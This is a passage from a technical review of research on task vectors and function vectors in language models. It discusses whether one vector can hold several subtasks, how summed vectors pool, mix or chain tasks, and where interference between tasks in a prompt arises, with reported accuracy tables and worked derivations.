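Li and colleagues infer that models divide a job into the smallest units that make sense on their own, and form a vector for each unit when they reach it. Their account explains why the list tasks last longer, since reversing a list is hard to divide into unrelated parts.

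Repeated tasks may last longer because the model can copy the pattern from its own output. If the input is "fall, everybody, intact", the model's first answer, "rise", gives it a worked example of the antonym task for the next step. In a mixed-generation task, "lower" doesn't indicate that "Greece" should become "Athens". Repeated tasks could therefore last longer than mixed ones even if the patched vector stopped having any direct effect after the first word.

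It is also possible that the state at the colon contains information about the later subtasks in a form that the model cannot use from there. In an ordinary run, the model can attend to the demonstrations when it reaches the second output. In the patched run, it has only the colon and its own first answer. The experiment shows that the saved state is not enough to produce the later outputs, but does not rule out that the state contains information about them.

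The vector may hold some information about later subtasks. In the largest Gemma model, vectors for the antonym task formed slightly different clusters depending on whether the task appeared alone, three times in a row or at the start of a mixed chain. Li and colleagues suggest that this could reflect differences in vocabulary or some information about the subtasks to come. If the vectors do contain such information, it is too weak or too indirect to make the model perform those subtasks.

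A more direct test would save the state just before the second output in a run with demonstrations and patch it into the same point of a run without demonstrations. If the model forms a new vector for each subtask, this state should restore the second subtask and have little effect on the others.

*One Task Vector Is Not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) provides similar evidence from more varied tasks. It introduces QuiteAFew, a dataset of 3,096 tasks with 30 input-output pairs each. In Llama-3-8B, task vectors worked best at around layer 15, near the middle of the model, but how well they worked depended heavily on the type of task. Complex tasks relied on several vectors for different subtasks.

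Multi-step reasoning may be even harder to capture in one vector. *CoT Vectors* (2025) applied the usual extraction method to problems that models solve by writing out their reasoning. The resulting vectors could help, but their effect varied greatly from layer to layer, and they failed in the middle layers, where vectors for simple tasks usually work best. The paper attributes this failure to the lack of a consistent direction for general reasoning in those layers. The result is consistent with each reasoning step needing its own state, but it does not show that such states exist.

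### A task vector as a single demonstration

The experiments so far show that one vector is sometimes insufficient, but they don't explain why. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose a mathematical reason in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They conjecture that a task vector works like a single demonstration, which the model makes by taking a weighted sum of the real ones. They call this idea "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" in the 2026 conference version of the paper.

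They developed it using linear attention, a simplified form of attention that omits the softmax and uses the match between two positions directly as the weight. In their setting, each demonstration is a pair of vectors x(i) and y(i), where y(i) = W x(i) and W is a hidden matrix that defines the task. Given n demonstrations and a query x, one layer of linear attention can make the following prediction, up to a constant factor:

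ŷ = Σ y(i) (x(i) · x), summed over the demonstrations

Each demonstrated output counts in proportion to how closely its input matches the query. This is the same as multiplying the query by an estimate of W:

W′ = Σ y(i) x(i)ᵀ

Each term in this sum is a rank-one matrix, so it sends every input to a multiple of the same output vector. Adding several terms can give a matrix of higher rank, which can send different inputs in different directions.

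Now suppose that the model first merges the demonstrations into a task vector with weights β(i). The vector contains one blended input, Σ β(i) x(i), and one blended output, Σ β(i) y(i). Patched into a prompt without demonstrations, it is the only pair available, so the estimate becomes:

W′ = (Σ β(i) y(i)) (Σ β(i) x(i))ᵀ

This matrix has rank one however many demonstrations went into it.

To see what is lost, suppose the task is to swap the two entries of a two-dimensional vector, and the demonstrations are (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0). The table shows the estimated matrix in each case, with a semicolon between its rows.

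| | Estimate W′ | Answer to (1, 0) | Answer to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate demonstrations | (0 1; 1 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| One merged demonstration, equal weights | (1 1; 1 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

With separate demonstrations, both answers are right. The merged demonstration is (1, 1) → (1, 1), which gives the same blend of the two outputs for either query. When multiplied out, the merged estimate contains the two correct terms, y(1)x(1)ᵀ and y(2)x(2)ᵀ, but also y(1)x(2)ᵀ and y(2)x(1)ᵀ, which cause the error by pairing each input with the wrong output.

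Dong and colleagues prove a more general result. If a rank-one matrix W sends x to y and y back to x, then y must equal x or −x. Applying a rank-one matrix twice is the same as applying it once and multiplying by some number c, so W² = cW. Applying W twice to x therefore gives x = cy, and applying it twice to y gives y = cx. Together these require c² = 1, so y = ±x.

The limit is less strict for a model that only has to rank its answers. With weights of 1 and −1 in the example above, the merged demonstration becomes (1, −1) → (−1, 1), and the answers to the two queries are (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Neither is exactly right, but the largest entry is in the right place in both, so a model that picks the highest-scoring token would make no mistakes.

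In another respect, the theory rules out too much. A rank-one matrix sends every query to a multiple of the same vector, so it could not give one capital for France and an unrelated one for Japan, which real task vectors do well. This is probably because a language model already has the capitals stored in its weights, and the vector only has to select which kind of fact to retrieve. When Dong and colleagues compared patched vectors with single demonstrations in small linear models, they used only rank-one tasks, for which one demonstration can be enough.

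The theory is more convincing as an explanation of how a task vector forms. Dong and colleagues prove that, in a restricted family of linear-attention models, a weighted sum of demonstrations at the arrow tokens is consistent with a point where the training loss is flat, and the small models they trained developed this structure. When they traced which tokens influenced the answer in a real language model, they found that the last arrow drew on all the demonstrated answers at layer 12, just before layer 13, where patching worked best.

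### Tasks that run in both directions

To test the limit on real language models, Dong and colleagues combined tasks with their inverses. A prompt might contain "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the model has to change the case of the letter it gets. They call these combinations bijection tasks. Each query has only one right answer, unlike a query in a prompt that mixes capital cities and languages.

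The table shows percentage accuracy for Llama-7B with ten demonstrations, either in the prompt or condensed into a task vector. The one-way columns show accuracy in each direction separately.

| Task | One way, demonstrations | One way, vector | Both ways, demonstrations | Both ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 100, 100 | 91, 99 | 100 | 55 |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 99, 100 | 95, 97 | 80 | 41 |
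| Singular and plural | 88, 94 | 78, 89 | 76 | 51 |
| English and Italian | 84, 82 | 78, 74 | 70 | 47 |

The vector performed well in each direction alone but much worse when the task included both. Letter case is the clearest example, because the model made no mistakes with the demonstrations present. With the vector, it usually found the right letter but could not tell which case to use. The two exceptions were copying a letter, where the vector scored 98 per cent, and antonyms, where it scored 73 per cent against 83 per cent with demonstrations. Dong and colleagues match these to the two cases that their proof allows, y = x and y = −x, although treating an antonym as the negative of a word is only approximate.

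The rank-one limit is only one possible cause of these failures. If the prompt produced an average of the vectors for "to upper case" and "to lower case", the model would split its probability between the two and be right about half the time. Accuracy would be similar under the just-in-time account. Each vector came from a prompt that ended with a different query from the one being tested. If the original query was a lower-case letter, the state at the arrow might have contained only "to upper case", which would be the right task for about half the test queries.

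Sorting the results by the query used for extraction would distinguish between these explanations. If the just-in-time account is right, a vector extracted from a prompt ending in a lower-case letter should work well on lower-case queries and badly on upper-case ones. If the vector is an equal average, it should do about equally badly on both, whatever the extraction query was.

Some newer methods avoid the problem by changing the vector to suit the query. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) describes several of these, including one that trains a small language model to generate a separate task vector for each input. This method could supply "to upper case" for "d" and "to lower case" for "D".

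### More than one vector

If a task vector works like a single demonstration, several vectors should work better than one. Dong and colleagues tested this by giving a model a few real demonstrations. They replaced the state at every arrow, not just the last, with a task vector from a different ten-demonstration prompt.

The gains were small. In Llama-13B, the extra vectors raised accuracy on bijection tasks from 60.4 to 61.8 per cent with one demonstration in the prompt, and from 70.4 to 72.5 per cent with four. In Pythia-12B, they added less than one percentage point. Demonstrations helped far more. With a single vector, Llama-13B's accuracy rose from 50.7 per cent with no demonstrations to 70.4 per cent with four.

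Dong and colleagues explain the small gains by saying that the model relies most on the last arrow, because only that arrow can attend to the whole prompt. Their vectors also all came from prompts that mixed both directions. Injecting one vector for each direction would better test whether a model can use separate vectors for separate pieces of a task.

Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, got much larger gains by training two vectors for each task and adding them to the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. They add the "readout" vector to the last token of the prompt and the tokens that introduce the answer, and the "context" vector to most of the rest of the prompt. Training adjusts only the two added vectors, using up to 256 labelled queries per text task.

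The method averaged 91.5 per cent accuracy on the 18 text tasks of Hendel and colleagues, in tests on five models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 90.8 per cent with 15 demonstrations in the prompt and 75.8 per cent with an ordinary task vector.

Ding and colleagues also trained a single vector shared by all the tokens. It did much worse, apparently because the tokens that produce the answer need a different change from the tokens that supply its context. Before training, the most helpful directions for the two groups were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities between −0.15 and 0.20. Two vectors beat the shared one by 43.7 percentage points in the third of cases where the directions agreed least, and by 27.5 points in the third where they agreed most.

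This does not show that complex tasks need one vector per subtask, because both trained vectors are for the same task and differ in where they act. The shared vector is also a poor substitute for an ordinary task vector, which acts only at the last token. Since the vectors were trained to produce the right answers, they show what can make a model do a task, which may be very different from what the model's own states contain.

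The same distinction weakens the idea that a vector is too small to hold more than one piece of work. In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress a prompt into one vector. The network weights each token's state at layer 12 and adds up the results. They then patched the sum into layer 2 at a placeholder token, in a prompt that otherwise contains only the query.

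With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method was 85.4 per cent accurate on eight types of task used in training. Accuracy was 86.9 per cent with the full written instruction and 34.0 per cent with no instruction. On three new types of task, the method was 63.0 per cent accurate, compared with 95.0 per cent for the full instruction. In a harder test, the vector had to carry a question from ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, while the model saw only the four possible answers. The model chose the right answer 77 per cent of the time.

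One vector can therefore carry much more than the name of a simple operation. Ardoin and colleagues build their vectors by combining states from across the prompt in a way the model normally doesn't. Their vectors therefore don't contradict the finding that a model's own state covers only the next subtask, but they suggest that this limit comes from how models use their states, not from a lack of room in the vector.

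### Rival answers and successive outputs

A supporter of the weighted-average account can reply that most of this evidence concerns a different situation. Xiong and colleagues gave models a single query with several acceptable answers, whereas Li and colleagues asked for several outputs in a fixed order, and Dong and colleagues used tasks in which the query determines the operation. A model may need separate states for three successive outputs and still average several tasks when they compete for the same output.

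Li and colleagues seem to accept this. They cite Xiong and colleagues' work as an example of a model condensing several possible outcomes into a single state. On this view, the just-in-time account describes how far ahead the vector reaches, and the weighted-average account describes what it contains when the next output is uncertain.

This reconciliation works only if the weights in the weighted-average account don't simply follow how often each task appears. In the "upper, Greece, artists" example, every demonstration contains one antonym, one capital and one translation. If frequency alone set the weights, the state at the colon would contain all three tasks in equal shares, and the model would often translate "upper" into French. Instead, the patched state mostly makes the model give the antonym. The weights must therefore depend on which tasks are possible for the next output, which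 the model has to infer from the order of the outputs.

The belief account needs a similar restriction, but here it improves the account. A belief about the next output already fit mixed prompts better than a belief about the whole prompt, and it would also explain the focus on the first subtask.

The just-in-time account is also too strong if it claims that a vector can hold only one simple task, because Xiong and colleagues made a model give probability to two tasks' answers by patching in one averaged vector. Some evidence also suggests that a single state can represent the parts of a larger task. *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision–Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process images and text, the vector for a complex visual reasoning task is close to the sum of the vectors for its subtasks. That similarity does not establish that the model could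 carry out every subtask from the one vector, which Li and colleagues' vectors did not enable.

One prompt could test the combined view directly. Suppose each demonstration has two outputs. The first is either the capital or the language of a country, chosen at random, and the second is either the antonym of a word or its French translation. If the state before the answer is an average over the tasks that could come next, patching it into a bare query should split the first output between the capital and the language and have little effect on the second. If the state averages every task in the prompt, it should already contain the antonym and translation vectors, with about the same weight as the other two.

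## Whether adding task vectors pools evidence, mixes tasks or chains steps

Adding two task vectors could pool evidence for one task, mix rival tasks or chain two steps. Suppose one vector is for naming a country's capital city and the other is for writing a word in upper case. Given "Italy →", mixing would split the model's probability between "Rome" and "ITALY", while chaining would produce "ROME".

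There is good support for the view that models pool evidence, and Xiong and colleagues' experiment with patching in averaged vectors is evidence that they can mix tasks. The evidence that they chain steps is weaker, because the closest experiments test something slightly different.

### One vector for each demonstration

The most direct test of pooling is in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. To isolate the contribution of one demonstration, the researchers blocked the last token's attention to everything except that demonstration and the query. They call the function vector that forms under this restriction a sub-function vector. A prompt with n demonstrations gives n of these, and the researchers tested whether a weighted sum of them reproduces the prompt's full function vector v:

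v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The fit used one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts, which is a stricter test than fitting new weights to each prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, the weighted sums had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the full vectors and a mean R² of at least 0.875.

These figures need a baseline, because prompts for the same task have similar vectors anyway. With sub-function vectors from the wrong prompts in the batch, the cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85, and R² often 0.70 to 0.80. Much of the good fit therefore comes from what the prompts have in common. Using the right demonstrations removes very roughly half of the remaining error.

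The researchers also added the fitted sums to prompts without demonstrations. Sums fitted for prompts with three or five demonstrations recovered most of the accuracy that the full vectors gave. In a smaller check on two tasks and two Gemma models, sums fitted for prompts with 20 demonstrations recovered 82 to 112 per cent of it, even though the fit was looser (R² of 0.69 to 0.90).

This result is natural because attention computes a weighted average. If we ignore the query, a head's output is exactly a weighted average of the outputs it would give if it could attend to only one demonstration at a time. Each demonstration's weight is its share of the head's attention.

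A good fit was still not guaranteed. A function vector in Gemma-2-2B combines 20 heads, which can divide their attention differently from one another and from prompt to prompt. Blocking a demonstration also changes the information gathered at the last token in earlier layers, which can change where later heads attend. The results suggest that these complications are fairly small. The regression allowed negative weights, but only four of the 100 in the paper's table are below zero, all of them slightly.

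This kind of pooling loses less information than the kind Dong and colleagues propose. In their theory, the model averages the demonstrations' inputs and outputs, which can erase the information about which output belongs to which input. But if each sub-function vector already represents the rule its demonstration illustrates, their average still represents that rule.

A model can also pool different kinds of evidence for one task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from short written instructions. Adding these to vectors from demonstrations gave complementary benefits. The two kinds of vector relied on partly different attention heads, so adding them did more than strengthen a single vector.

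### Why some demonstrations count for more

Demonstrations do not all get the same weight, partly because they affect one another. In the lower layers, each demonstration can attend to the ones before it, so its representation depends on them. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* calls this contextualisation, and measures its effect by comparing the normal model with one in which demonstrations could not attend to one another or exchange information with the query. The last token could still attend to all of them.

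They used prompts in which about two thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous. For example, "let → let" fits both the past-tense task and a word-copying task, while "make → made" fits only the past-tense task. In prompts with ten demonstrations, three of them unambiguous, blocking contextualisation left those three with 32 per cent of the function-vector heads' attention to demonstrations, barely more than the 30 per cent they would get from an equal split. With contextualisation, their share rose to 61 per cent, so each unambiguous demonstration got on average about 3.6 times as much attention as each ambiguous one.

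The fitted weights changed in a similar way. The table shows them for prompts with five demonstrations in Gemma-2-2B. In the past-tense prompts, only the second and fourth demonstrations were unambiguous.

| Task | Contextualisation | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Blocked | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Capitals | Normal | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
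| Ambiguous past tense | Blocked | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguous past tense | Normal | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

With contextualisation blocked, later demonstrations generally had more weight. The two unambiguous past-tense demonstrations had 77 per cent of the total weight in the normal model, compared with 46 per cent when contextualisation was blocked. But weight doesn't depend only on how informative a demonstration is. In the capitals prompts, the second demonstration had about twice the weight of the first, although neither was ambiguous.

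Contextualisation could improve a function vector in two ways. It could change how much attention each demonstration gets, through the query and key vectors, or what the heads read from it, through the value vectors. To separate these, the researchers took the queries and keys from one version of the model and the values from the other. Let F(QK, V) be the accuracy that the resulting function vector gives, with 1 for contextualised and 0 for blocked. The contribution of queries and keys is:

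φ(QK) = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

This averages the gains from contextualising the queries and keys before the values and after them. The formula for the values is the same with the roles reversed, and the two contributions always add up to the total gain. Suppose accuracy is 40 per cent with neither contextualised, 60 with only queries and keys, 45 with only values and 70 with both. Queries and keys then contribute 22.5 of the 30 points gained, and values contribute 7.5.

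The researchers calculated this for 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, number of demonstrations and ordering. Queries and keys contributed at least five points in 146 combinations, and values did so in 56. In only three combinations did values reach this threshold when queries and keys did not. Contextualisation therefore helps mainly by directing attention to the right demonstrations.

The researchers also tested which parts of the prompt lead the last token's query vector to favour the unambiguous demonstrations. They computed this vector from a prompt whose demonstrations came from an unrelated task, then patched it into the original run. In most ambiguous tasks, this moved attention away from the unambiguous demonstrations. Changing only the prompt's final query mainly reduced the total attention to demonstrations. In the capitalisation task, however, the final query had more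 influence on which demonstrations the heads favoured.

### From ambiguous prompts to mixed prompts

The demonstration "let → let" fits two tasks, but its prompt is ambiguous rather than mixed because the past-tense rule explains every demonstration. The researchers suggest that adding sub-function vectors could also explain task superposition, where the demonstrations require different rules. They infer this from prompts with one correct task, and they acknowledge that tasks may still compete in later parts of the model.

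Their theoretical model gives some support to the inference. It has one attention head, two tasks with outputs of 1 or −1, and training prompts that each come from a single task. Training penalises errors, long vectors and outputs that change abruptly as the vector changes. The paper proves that if the best solution does better than chance, it maps all unambiguous demonstrations of task A to the same vector u and all those of task B to −u. Ambiguous demonstrations get no attention when an unambiguous one is present. Where the tasks disagree, the output changes linearly as the vector moves between u and −u.

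The theorem does not cover mixed prompts, but we can work out what such a model would do with one. Suppose that a prompt has 12 unambiguous demonstrations of A and 8 of B, and that the head attends to them equally. The combined vector is:

0.6u + 0.4(−u) = 0.2u

The output is then one fifth of the way from the neutral midpoint to A's answer, so it is an average of the two tasks' answers, weighted 60 to 40 towards A. A model trained only on single tasks could therefore respond to a mixture in proportion to the demonstrations. This may help explain why Xiong and colleagues' small models did so, even though they were trained without mixed prompts.

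The result depends on equal attention, which the theorem does not guarantee when the two tasks appear together. In a real model, contextualisation might make the representations of later demonstrations depend on earlier ones, which could favour whichever task came first. A sub-function vector may therefore not belong to just one task. For example, the vector for a capitals demonstration that follows several language demonstrations could already contain information about the language task.

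Researchers could test this by extracting sub-function vectors from mixed prompts, with and without contextualisation. If the weighted-average account is right, the fitted weights for each task's demonstrations should sum to roughly that task's mixing proportion. The fit should also be about as good as for single-task prompts, since a much worse fit would mean that mixing tasks adds something that no demonstration contributes alone.

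### Exchanging one part of a task for another

Todd and colleagues went further and used arithmetic to construct a vector for a task they had not extracted it from. Their inputs were lists, such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted function vectors for copying the first item ("Italy"), giving the capital of the first item ("Rome") and copying the last item ("France"). They then combined these to make a vector for giving the capital of the last item ("Paris"):

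Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

The formula works if each vector is the sum of a common part, a part that selects an item, and a part that transforms it. The parts for "first" and "copy" then cancel, leaving the parts for "last" and "capital".

The table shows percentage accuracy on the eight transformations tested this way, using either ten demonstrations in the prompt, a function vector extracted directly from demonstrations of the target task, or the vector made by arithmetic.

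| Task on the last item | GPT-J: demonstrations / direct / arithmetic | Llama 2 13B: demonstrations / direct / arithmetic | Llama 2 70B: demonstrations / direct / arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 25 / 2 / 7 | 53 / 26 / 17 | 67 / 43 / 47 |
| Capitalise | 91 / 64 / 76 | 94 / 63 / 70 | 99 / 93 / 95 |
| Country's capital | 32 / 15 / 60 | 86 / 73 / 37 | 81 / 91 / 94 |
| English to French | 45 / 16 / 6 | 75 / 32 / 12 | 84 / 13 / 17 |
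| Past tense | 89 / 18 / 29 | 96 / 22 / 24 | 98 / 93 / 94 |
| Plural | 90 / 28 / 29 | 89 / 43 / 53 | 98 / 69 / 69 |
| Capitalised first letter | 75 / 76 / 95 | 85 / 89 / 89 | 67 / 60 / 68 |
| Product's company | 35 / 30 / 41 | 47 / 44 / 60 | 49 / 34 / 34 |

In 20 of the 24 cases, the constructed vector did at least as well as the direct one, so comparing it with demonstrations alone understates how well the arithmetic worked. On French translation in Llama 2 70B, the constructed vector scored 17 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for demonstrations, but the direct vector scored only 13 per cent. The main problem there was that function vectors did not capture the task well, whether or not they were added. The clearest failure of the arithmetic itself was for capitals in Llama 2 13B, where the direct vector scored 73 per cent and the constructed one 37 per cent.

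In a few cases, the constructed vector worked better than the demonstrations. GPT-J gave the capital of the last country in the list 60 per cent of the time with the constructed vector and 32 per cent with demonstrations. However, the last country is also closest to the answer, so the model might choose it by default. Adding the vector for ordinary, single-country capitals to the same lists would be a useful control, because that vector doesn't encode choosing the last item.

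Todd and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic works because selecting a word and transforming it use complementary mechanisms. The arithmetic does not show that adding vectors can chain two separate steps, because First-Capital already combines selection with transformation and the formula only replaces "first" with "last". A chain such as "find the capital, then write it in upper case" would require two transformations, the second applied to the result of the first.

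### Adding questions about the same object

*On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision–Language Models* tests a plain sum, with no subtraction. Shi, Wei and Inoue used three models that process both images and text. Each basic task concerned one attribute of an object, such as colour or size, and each complex task combined two. In one example, the model has to judge whether "red cube" describes an image. They extracted a vector for each basic task from prompts with three demonstrations, then added the sum of the two vectors to the model's state on a new question.

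The images came from CLEVR, which contains simple computer-generated objects, and GQA, which contains photographs. The table gives the average accuracy across tasks.

| Model | Images (number of complex tasks) | Three demonstrations | Direct vector | Sum of two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-8B | CLEVR (10) | 73.5% | 68.5% | 66.5% |
| IDEFICS-8B | GQA (3) | 71.3% | 62.3% | 65.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLEVR (5) | 68.6% | 41.8% | 19.6% |
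| LLaVA-1.5-7B | GQA (3) | 67.7% | 61.3% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | CLEVR (5) | 55.6% | 64.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | GQA (3) | 65.7% | 63.3% | 59.7% |

In IDEFICS-8B, the sums worked about as well as the direct vectors and much better than sums of randomly chosen attribute vectors, which averaged 38.6 per cent on CLEVR and 26.3 per cent on GQA. In the other two models, the sums worked on GQA but mostly failed on CLEVR.

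Adding task vectors sometimes let IDEFICS-8B combine three attributes. On colour, size and material, the summed vector scored 96 per cent, compared with 86 for the direct vector and 58 for a random sum. But on shape, colour and position, the summed vector scored 52 per cent, compared with 77 for the direct vector.

The results vary too much to support a general rule of addition. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on the shape-and-colour task in GQA, the direct vector scored 1 per cent when taken from two demonstrations and 65 per cent when taken from three. The summed vector's score rose from 24 to 69 per cent.

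The geometric evidence is less convincing than the accuracy figures. On CLEVR, the sums in Qwen2-VL-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.90 with the direct vectors, but mostly failed. The sums in IDEFICS-8B mostly worked, even though their similarity was only 0.74 to 0.83. Random sums in Qwen also had similarities of 0.76 to 0.80, probably because all these vectors share a large common part. A sum can therefore be close in direction to the direct vector and still lack what the model needs to do the task.

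Even where adding task vectors works, the model is not chaining steps. It can check an object's colour and size in either order, or at the same time, because neither check needs the result of the other.

### What a chain would require

Adding task vectors does not specify an order, which a chain of steps often needs. Suppose one task adds 10 to a number and another doubles it. Starting from 699, adding first gives 1,418 and doubling first gives 1,408. The two task vectors have the same sum in either case, so that sum could produce a chain only if something else determined the order, such as one operation normally happening in an earlier layer.

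A model may not carry out the steps of a composite task separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, examined two-step tasks, such as finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish. In a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, they could usually detect the English antonym in the middle layers before the Spanish answer appeared. But when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director's name, even when the model gave the right year. If the model goes directly from film to year, we have little reason to expect its vector for the whole task to equal the sum of the vectors for the two steps.

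Models often fail at chains even when the prompt demonstrates them. Khandelwal and Pavlick took examples on which a model could do each step separately and counted how often it failed to do both together. Across four tasks, the failure rate was 72 per cent for the smallest Llama 3 model and 39 per cent for the largest, which has 405 billion parameters. If adding task vectors fails to produce a chain, the reason may be only that the model cannot do the chain in a single step. To test addition fairly, researchers should use queries that the model answers correctly when the prompt demonstrates the whole chain.

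Prompts that demonstrate both the separate steps and the chain provide some evidence about which behaviour is the default. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used prompts that contained demonstrations of two operations, usually some of the combination, and a query that required both. A symbol marked each operation. An asterisk meant "replace both words with their opposites", so "* Dry Lie" became "Wet Stand", and a hash sign meant "swap the words", so "Sad Less #" became "Less Sad". With both symbols, "* Eager Proud #" became "Humble Listless".

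The 12 models generally got worse at combining two operations when the prompt contained more demonstrations of each one separately, though more demonstrations of the combination helped. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5 per cent as the demonstrations of each operation increased from 2 to 30. The models often did only one of the two operations, and they were more likely to do an operation alone when the prompt contained more demonstrations of it.

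This looks more like mixing than chaining. The models seemed to treat the combination as a third task that competed with the other two, even though the two tasks were compatible and the query's symbols indicated both operations. Liu and colleagues did not extract task vectors, so the result does not show whether the vectors mixed.

### Averages, plain sums and rival answers

The sum v₁ + v₂ is twice the average of v₁ and v₂, so the sum and the average point in the same direction and differ only in strength. Whether the weights sum to one is therefore a weak explanation for why some results show a mixture of tasks and others a composite task.

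Strength can still matter, especially when researchers add a vector to the existing state instead of overwriting it. A plain sum adds both task vectors at full strength, whereas an equal average adds each at half strength, which may be too little to trigger either task properly. Overwriting makes the difference smaller, because most language models rescale the state before each layer uses it. The studies differ in method as well as in weights. Xiong and colleagues overwrote the state with an average, while Todd and colleagues added their vectors, as did Shi, Wei and Inoue.

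The weights in Todd and colleagues' formula also sum to one (1 + 1 − 1 = 1), so the result keeps the common part of the vectors at its normal strength, as an average does. Unlike an average, the result lies outside the triangle formed by the three original vectors, because one weight is negative.

Whether the tasks are compatible probably matters more, because addition combines them correctly only when they act on different parts of the input. *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which inputs have two separate parts and each simple task acts on one of them. Suppose one task doubles the first number in a pair and the other triples the second. For the input (3, 5), the tasks give (6, 0) and (0, 15), which add up to (6, 15), the right answer for both. If both tasks instead apply to the same number, 3, their answers are 6 and 9. These add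 up to 15 and average 7.5, but doubling 3 and then tripling the result gives 18.

This fits most of the evidence. No single answer satisfies both of the copying tasks that Xiong and colleagues patched, whereas colour and size are compatible, as are selecting an item and transforming it. The same kind of sum could therefore produce a mixture when the tasks conflict and a composite task when they are compatible, depending on what the later layers can do with it.

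Capitals and upper case would be a good pair for testing this, because "Rome" and "ITALY" are rival answers but "ROME" combines both tasks. In one model, researchers could add the vector

a·v(capital) + b·v(upper case)

to "Italy →" and vary a and b separately. They would measure the probabilities of all three complete answers, using only countries for which the model succeeds at the chain when it has demonstrations. If the strength of the vectors is what matters, an equal average (a = b = 0.5) should divide the probability between "Rome" and "ITALY", and a plain sum (a = b = 1) should produce "ROME". If compatibility is what matters, "ROME" should be common in both cases, as long as the vectors are strong enough to work at all. If "ROME" stays rare at every strength but a vector extracted directly from the chain produces it, adding the two vectors does not chain the tasks. Repeating the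 experiment by overwriting the state would show how much the method of insertion matters.

The list tasks allow another test, based on Todd and colleagues' formula. If the formula were exact, the average of First-Capital and Last-Copy would be identical to the average of First-Copy and Last-Capital. Averaging the first pair should then make "Italy" and "Paris" just as likely as "Rome" and "France", the answers to the two tasks being averaged. If all four answers appear, the model is mixing the parts of the tasks regardless of which parts belong together. If only "Rome" and "France" appear, each vector must contain something that ties its parts together, which the formula leaves out.

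## Where interference between coexisting tasks arises

Interference can arise when attention heads gather information from the demonstrations, when two task vectors share one hidden state, or when later layers turn that state into an answer. The resulting errors look much the same, so the output alone rarely shows which stage caused them.

### Earlier demonstrations that no longer apply

The simplest case is a prompt that switches from one task to another. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, studied such switches in 12-layer transformers that they trained from scratch. Each demonstration paired two numbers, x₁ and x₂, with an output y from one of two kinds of function:

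linear: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

quadratic: y = (w₁x₁² + w₂x₂²) / √3

The weights w₁ and w₂ were random for each function. Every training sequence used a single function, so the models were never trained on a switch between functions. In the main test, a prompt began with up to 20 linear examples, continued with up to 20 quadratic ones and ended with a quadratic query. The team averaged the error over 1,000 trials for each combination of example counts, and also ran the test in the opposite order.

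The error grew with the number of linear examples. It shrank as quadratic examples followed, but each extra one helped less than the one before. The models failed to use the evidence fully, because two noiseless examples are normally enough to work out two unknown weights. Without any linear examples, the models made almost no error after more than two quadratic ones. After a run of linear examples, they still made errors at that point, although the prompt contained the same information about the quadratic function.

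Simple averaging would produce a similar pattern. Suppose the model's prediction is an average of what the two functions predict, weighted by the number of examples of each. With L linear and Q quadratic examples, the squared error is proportional to:

(L / (L + Q))²

After 20 linear examples, this falls from 1 to 0.64 with five quadratic examples, 0.44 with ten and 0.25 with 20. Fitting the formula to the measured errors would show how closely the models follow it.

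The order of training also mattered. Models trained on linear functions first and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest from linear examples, while models trained on a random mixture of the two throughout recovered slowest. The sequentially trained models' fast recovery may have little to do with skill at switching, though. They did much worse when the prompt switched from quadratic to linear, which Rød and colleagues attribute to forgetting during training. A model that has partly forgotten linear functions may have less to confuse with quadratic ones.

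These experiments show that outdated examples cause errors, but not where in the model the problem arises. The output is a single number, so the model can't assign probability to two answers, and any compromise between them counts as an error. A useful follow-up would replace the linear examples with examples of a different quadratic function. If the errors were similar, the cause would be the outdated examples rather than the change in the type of function.

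### A theory of averaging across tasks

Li, Ding and Hu (2026) analyse this kind of interference mathematically in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*. Continual learning usually means training a model on one task after another, which can damage its earlier skills. In their setting, the weights stay fixed and the tasks appear one after another in the prompt.

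Their model is a single layer of linear attention in which each position can attend only to earlier ones. The prompt contains T regression tasks with M demonstrations each. Task t has a hidden weight vector w(t), and its outputs are y = w(t) · x. If the training prompts are long, M is large and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, the prediction for a query directly after task t's demonstrations is approximately:

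ŷ = x · [w(1) + w(2) + … + w(t)] / t

This is a small version of the weighted-average account, because each task's weight is its share of the demonstrations so far. But the query belongs to task t alone, so the average is usually wrong. The expected squared error is the squared distance between the average and the right weights:

error = ‖[w(1) + … + w(t)] / t − w(t)‖²

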